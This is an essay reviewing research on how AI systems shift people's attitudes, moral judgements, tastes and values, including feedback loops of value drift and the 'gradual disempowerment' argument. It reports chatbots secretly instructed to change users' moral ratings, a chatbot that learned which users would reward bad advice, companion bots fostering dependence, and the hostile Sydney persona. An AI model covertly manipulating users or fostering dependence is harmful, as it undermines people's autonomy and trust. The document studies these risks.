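These results are reassuring about the risk of a company quietly adding an instruction to its chatbot. They are much weaker evidence about a system that learns to influence people because its training rewards it, since nobody trained this chatbot on whether it succeeded. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to identify which simulated users would reward bad advice, whereas this one followed the same cautious instruction with everybody. It also had to bring up a particular subject, while an assistant that praised ambition a little more than loyalty could do so whenever it gave advice. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded.

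### Opinions picked up while writing

Hidden influence can be much stronger when people are already working on the subject. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences, favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes were about half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale, roughly the same shift as in the open conversation about basic income.

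Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a study of biased autocomplete suggestions on issues including the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, calls the bias "the subtlest of manipulations". Most participants didn't notice it, and warning them about it made little difference.

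Attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with such a tool, offers a likely explanation. Writers evaluated and developed the tool's ideas instead of searching their own memories for ideas. A person can reject a suggested sentence about the cost of prisons and still keep thinking about that topic. The attitude survey followed the writing task, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

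### Moral judgements

Experiments on moral judgement usually measure people's verdicts on particular acts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For four other cases, they had unrelated conversations with another chatbot. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the cases again.

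| What the chatbot tried to do | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a lenient rating stricter | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make a strict rating more lenient | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Nothing | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt. The changes lasted for two weeks, though only 26 people had any ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise.

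One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. People often change their answers to the same moral question with no AI trying to influence them, as Keswani and colleagues found with kidney patients. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they had little room to move towards it. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but pushing each rating in a randomly chosen direction would have been more convincing.

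The experiment also probably did not change anyone's moral values, contrary to its title. Someone might judge the manager less harshly after hearing about his circumstances but still care just as much about fairness. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted only slightly and inconsistently, which would be odd if their values had changed.

### Tastes, and the wish for a companion

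The closest evidence on tastes comes from companion chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones were formal. Each of 2,028 British adults was randomly assigned one version and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

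At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Over the month, they felt less understood by the AI, and the conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

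Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting separating from liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The finding is relevant to Heathwood's doubt that anyone could go on strongly wanting a drug that gave them no pleasure. It doesn't refute him, because the participants still got some pleasure from the chatbot, but their pleasure fell while their wish for more grew.

This trial comes closest of all these trials to showing an AI system giving people a new preference, one that would make money for the system's owner. It doesn't show that people came to prefer the chatbot to their friends, or that the new preference lasted beyond the month.

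*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period but lacks a randomized control group. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But people who were already losing touch with their friends may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. Almost two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, and the researchers could correct for this only statistically.

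### Lasting values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring broad values. Participants completed a standard questionnaire, rating how much they resembled each of the people it described. Their answers show how much weight they give to personal aims, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others.

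Two hundred American adults advised strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the current city. They filled in a different part of the questionnaire after each dilemma. Before giving advice on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

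Compared with the readers, participants who had a conversation shifted towards personal aims by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

After the third dilemma, the value profiles of the people who had talked to a chatbot were still about 60 per cent as far from where they started as they had been at the peak. By then the readers had moved a similar distance towards personal aims, perhaps simply from advising people and answering questions about values. Without the readers for comparison, much of the chatbot's effect would have appeared to last.

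Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed which values were active during a decision but not the person's lasting order of priorities. Even a temporary change could matter to someone who accepts a job while it lasts. Lasting changes may also be possible with a system designed to produce them. The researchers cite an earlier experiment, apparently without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

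None of these trials shows an AI system changing a lasting value, but none was designed to detect a change that takes years. A better test would randomly assign people to different assistants, follow them for several years, and question them again some time after they stopped using the assistants. Comparing assistants would be easier than finding people willing to go without one for years, but it would miss any change that all the assistants cause. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted people's values in nearly the same direction and by similar amounts, so a comparison between their users would have found almost no difference.

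## Value drift across a society without a manipulator

If every popular assistant nudges people in the same direction, the change may show up in what the whole society writes, buys and approves of. Developers then train the next assistants on data from that society. This loop could move the society's values a long way even if no system is rewarded for moving them and no company intends it.

The loop has five steps:

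1. Developers train a model on what people have written and on how they rate its replies.
2. The model favours some views over others, often the ones most common in its training data.
3. People who use it for advice and drafting take on some of those views.
4. They write and rate accordingly, and companies store the results as human data.
5. Developers train the next model on that data.

Suppose 60 of 100 people think an ageing parent is best off in professional care, while 40 would take the parent in. A model that gives everyone the more common answer recommends professional care. If a tenth of the remaining minority switches to the majority view with each new model, only about 14 people still want to take a parent in after ten models. Each model reflects the majority view of its time, and nobody sets out to persuade anyone. The tenth is an invented figure and may be too high, since the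 effects of AI persuasion mostly faded in the trials that followed people for months. But people who consult a model every week encounter the same view again before the previous effect has faded.

Filtering machine-written text out of training data doesn't help here, because the text comes from people. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that such remedies assume an AI-free human baseline still exists to sample from. The inaction baseline has the same problem at this scale, because once everyone has an assistant, nobody without one is left for comparison.

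*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes the loop in a hypothetical radiology department. Junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, and senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise. Both increasingly confirm what the system suggests, and the system learns from their confirmations. The hospital has some chance of noticing the problem because missed tumours will eventually be discovered, but there is no test that will reveal whether a society's view of what children owe their parents has gone wrong.

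### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a loop would fix a belief in place. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a fresh but imprecise measurement and combines it with the adviser's latest estimate, which pools everyone's estimates. People treat the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count those twice.

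Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the adviser's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the adviser. Trust of 1 means treating the other's opinion as being as reliable as one's own. The group locks in to a false answer if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies the confidence behind an old opinion. If it is below 1, old opinions fade and fresh measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the errors in the first few measurements determine what everyone ends up believing. Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching the truth in this second case is zero.

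With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But this depends on how the adviser pools opinions. If it trusts each of 100 people at 0.1, their combined opinion counts for ten times as much as one person's would at full trust. If it instead divides a fixed amount of trust among them, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and lock-in requires people to trust the adviser more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Whether language models learn from their users in a similar way is an empirical question.

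The model also assumes that there is a true answer, which there may not be for a value. The loss of diversity does carry over to values, and Qiu and colleagues looked for it in a simulation. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with differing opinions from an online debating forum, for example on whether a falling population is good for future generations. The same language model played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people took the authority for an expert and updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, they began in two camps, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9.

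The move to the extremes may come from the language model's own tendencies, since people who keep hearing a summary of their own opinions would probably meet in the middle. The simulated people also never received new evidence about the topic, which would normally pull them away from a mistaken consensus.

WildChat is a collection of conversations that real users had with versions of ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues then analysed 837,989 of these conversations, from 167,062 users. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, picked out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how closely related these were. Over the year, the diversity of these ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three times a new version replaced an old one, the trend in diversity turned downwards.

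The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it has other possible causes. A version that was better at essays might attract more students, whose essay topics resemble one another. To rule this out, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually. All six of their measures showed less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. The messages also show which ideas people brought up, which is a poor guide to what they value. Someone may ask about nothing but abortion for a month without changing their view of it. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised trials, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

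People may also slow the narrowing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The full loop, in which people's more uniform output trains the next models, was still unstudied a year after the Lock-in Hypothesis appeared, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation*.

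### A culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing power. It treats culture as a population of ideas, practices and values that compete to spread. Until now, these have all needed people to carry them. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ones spread too, but an ideology that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear when their community failed.

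AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them, and could eventually do most of this among themselves. Ideas could then spread because models reproduce them easily, whether or not they help anyone. Ruining its followers would also do less to limit an ideology's spread, because AI systems could keep spreading it without them.

An early example is Sydney, a moody, defensive and sometimes hostile chatbot persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt the same persona. Sydney completed the loop from model output to training data and back to model output, though it was a pattern of chatbot behavior rather than something people came to value.

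Kulveit and colleagues say societies develop "antibodies" to new dangers, as they slowly did to spam and online radicalisation, but AI could produce and test new ideologies faster than people learn to recognise them. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between developers, who can update a model within days, and laws and customs, which take months or years to respond.

The values expressed in a society's work could shift before anyone's own values do. Sharma and colleagues, who studied the Claude conversations, suggest that people working with AI will outcompete people working alone, even if the AI-assisted work expresses somewhat different values. Suppose a publisher that drafts children's books with AI releases ten times as many as its rivals, and its stories emphasise personal success a little more and loyalty a little less. Fewer children will then grow up reading about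 loyalty, even though the publisher's editors may care about it as much as ever.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider connections than before but remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme outcome, most culture passes between machines, and people can't follow it or benefit from it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture forms people's preferences, so they don't judge it only by whether people like it, but they think one can still ask how different cultures affect human welfare.

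In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and Jedlička thinks a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition is implausible. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank, so the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a backlash or a major conflict. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth change, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed, or that people would fight back over culture as readily as over jobs.

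*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people wouldn't experience a cultural shift as a loss. People who lose their jobs or their votes can tell that they have lost something, but a cultural shift changes the standards people would use to judge the loss, so they experience it as wanting different things. This claim seems more plausible for the grandchildren of the first generation affected. It seems too strong for the first generation itself, whose members remember how things were and can complain about the change, as parents have long complained about their children's values.

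Even if nobody started a drift in values, someone may later become its manipulator. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) notes that a few companies and governments hold the data and computing power needed to measure and steer culture. If one of them notices a drift that suits it, it can let the drift continue.

### Is it bad if later generations want different things?

The economist Robin Hanson has long thought that people worry too much about this. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his reply to Chalmers's paper on the singularity, compares future robots to foreigners. People live peacefully with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which require predictable behaviour but not shared values. Shared values can make competition worse. Rich newcomers who love sea views as much as you do will outbid you for a house on the coast, while those who prefer mountains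 will leave it to you. Hanson later added that values do make a difference, but that the obsession with them distracts people from keeping the peace.

Treaties can protect people from robots with different goals, but not from changes in people's own values. In a debate recounted in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson said that wealth has been undoing the values people adopted when they took up farming, and that the prediction he was most confident in was that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he argues that the usual reasons for fearing AI systems' values would apply to any descendants who had changed. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he goes further and counts AI systems as descendants. He argues that most of what people now pass on is culture and that AI systems will inherit our laughter, friendship,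 art and law, so we should let them adapt as we would let children.

A participant in the debate Lantz describes was happy for her tastes in food to change, but she did not want to stop valuing food she enjoys. Over past generations, specific tastes changed a great deal, while the values underlying them perhaps changed less. The fact that values have always changed also doesn't show that the changes were good. People judge the past by the values they ended up with, so almost any drift will look like progress to them.

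Hanson also observed, in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, that if change speeds up and lifespans don't shorten, values will change more within a lifetime and the generations alive together will conflict more. He has since become alarmed about drift itself. Kulveit and colleagues cite his warnings from 2023 and 2024 that cultures now face too little selection for what promotes human welfare, which could lead to catastrophic harm. Faggella interviews him in *A Successor Must be Adaptive* about his fear that civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar mechanism, but a highly adaptive culture could still be one that people today would hate.

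The novelist and critic C. S. Lewis worried about the opposite case, in which one generation decides what all later ones will value. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a few hundred "Conditioners" who could do this because eugenics and scientific education had given them mastery over human nature. Lewis thought earlier teachers also shaped the young, but passed on a morality that bound them too, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The Conditioners are more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Similarly, a Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country is passing on a value he shares if he believes it himself, but is conditioning his son if he only finds the belief useful.

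Carlsmith, in an essay on Lewis's book, takes the worry seriously but rejects the claim that only an objective morality can keep such influence from being tyranny. Someone who doesn't believe in an objective morality can still care whether people consent, understand what is happening and can leave. Carlsmith also separates changing an existing person's values from influencing which people will exist. Rewiring someone who loves paperclips to love joy overrides what that person wants, while creating someone who loves joy overrides nobody, and the new person chooses as freely as anyone else. Creating people can still be tyrannical, as it surely would be if a dictator filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

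Young children fit neither description well, because they already exist but don't yet have settled values for a parent to respect. Carlsmith thinks adults remain partly like this too, and that friends and artists help form one another's values all the time. He also thinks that if the people who care about the future decline to influence its values, then chance, natural selection and whoever is less scrupulous will influence them instead.

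The feedback loop has no Conditioners, so Lewis's accusation applies to no one. But if the loop did lock in, the people whose writing happened to train the early models would have the kind of power over later generations that he feared, without having chosen it.

Wei Dai worries that human values may stop working properly even if AI systems are trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Wei Dai suspects that people's values do too. Helpful AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or invent pleasures they can't resist. By searching for what people like most, it could in effect be searching for flaws in their judgement. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Few people could rely on instinct to tell whether they may switch the game off, or whether saving it first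 makes a difference. People can check their instincts and careful reasoning against each other, but a very persuasive argument can still be wrong. If Wei Dai is right, a system that honestly follows people's values can still bring about situations where those values are little better than random.

### Following values or fixing them

An AI system that serves a society for centuries must decide how to respond when the society's values change. The dilemma is easiest to see by comparing a change that most people now regard as progress with one they would dread.

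| What happens | A system that follows current values | A system that keeps the original values |
|---|---|---|
| A slave-owning society comes to reject slavery | Helps to end it | Defends it |
| A humane society comes to enjoy cruelty | Helps to provide it | Resists it |

Each system gets one case right. To get both right, a system would need to tell the changes apart by something other than the fact that values have changed.

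Slavery is the standard example of a wrong that fixed values would have preserved, but it also suggests a partial answer. Enslaved people objected to slavery all along, so a system that recorded everyone's preferences and weighted them equally would have had strong reason to oppose it from the start. One test of a change in values, then, is whether it answers an objection that somebody already had under the old values. This distinguishes the end of slavery from a new taste for cruelty, which would answer no such objection. The test doesn't help where those who suffer can't object in words, as with animals, or where a whole society, victims included, has learned to accept a wrong.

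There are other reasons not to lock in present values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that natural selection has shaped some human values in ways that discredit them. For instance, a bias towards one's own group might have spread because it helped our ancestors compete, which is no evidence that the bias is fair. *Culture in the Code* (2026) adds that a civilisation that optimises for one idea of flourishing has decided what it means to be human before fully considering the question.

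In the discussion under Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Wei Dai argues that systems which keep relying on people's guidance inherit the drift in those people's values, while a system with a fixed goal could avoid some of it. Shah replies that the goal must come from people too, so it would contain their mistakes. Wei Dai suggests having the system defer to idealised people, much as Coherent Extrapolated Volition does. Shah asks why real people couldn't decide to defer to idealised people later. Wei Dai answers that real people might be corrupted first, and Shah accepts that this could be an advantage of a fixed goal. Wei Dai still considers the two approaches about equally unpromising.

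### Slower, more varied and reversible change

Slower value change would give societies time to see the results of one change before making the next. If it takes twenty years to learn how growing up with AI companions affects children, and customs change every five years, a society will have made four changes by the time it has evidence about the first. But slower change would also preserve bad values as well as good ones. A limit on how fast a society's values could change would have delayed the abolition of slavery, for example.

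In the model by Qiu and colleagues, dividing people among separate advisers can prevent lock-in. With 100 people, one adviser and trust of 0.2 in each direction, confidence in an old opinion grows fourfold on each trip around the loop between people and adviser. If ten separate advisers serve ten people each, the factor is 0.4 and the group finds the truth. Dividing people further does not always help, because a personal assistant and its only user can still lock each other in if each trusts the other more than itself. The advisers must also be independent. Ten companies' chatbots may amount to a single adviser if they train on the same text or on one another's output. That would fit the trial by Rahman and colleagues, in which chatbots from three companies caused similar shifts.

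Governments could try to enforce variety or protect human culture directly. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only moves the problem to the state, because a state that decides what counts as acceptable culture also gains power over how citizens judge it. They favour measuring the problem first, for example by tracking how much popular media humans still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. They also propose faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

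Reversibility could help with both sides of the dilemma, since it allows change without making it final. Carlsmith wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term future. A society could keep old models and archives, and avoid permanent changes to human biology. But these measures only help if people want to go back, and if *Memetic Capture* is right, a society that has drifted far enough won't think anything needs to be undone.

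Communities that use little AI could help with this. They would preserve other ways of living, supply critics whose values the loop hadn't formed, and give researchers a comparison group they otherwise lack. But these communities would have trouble competing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.
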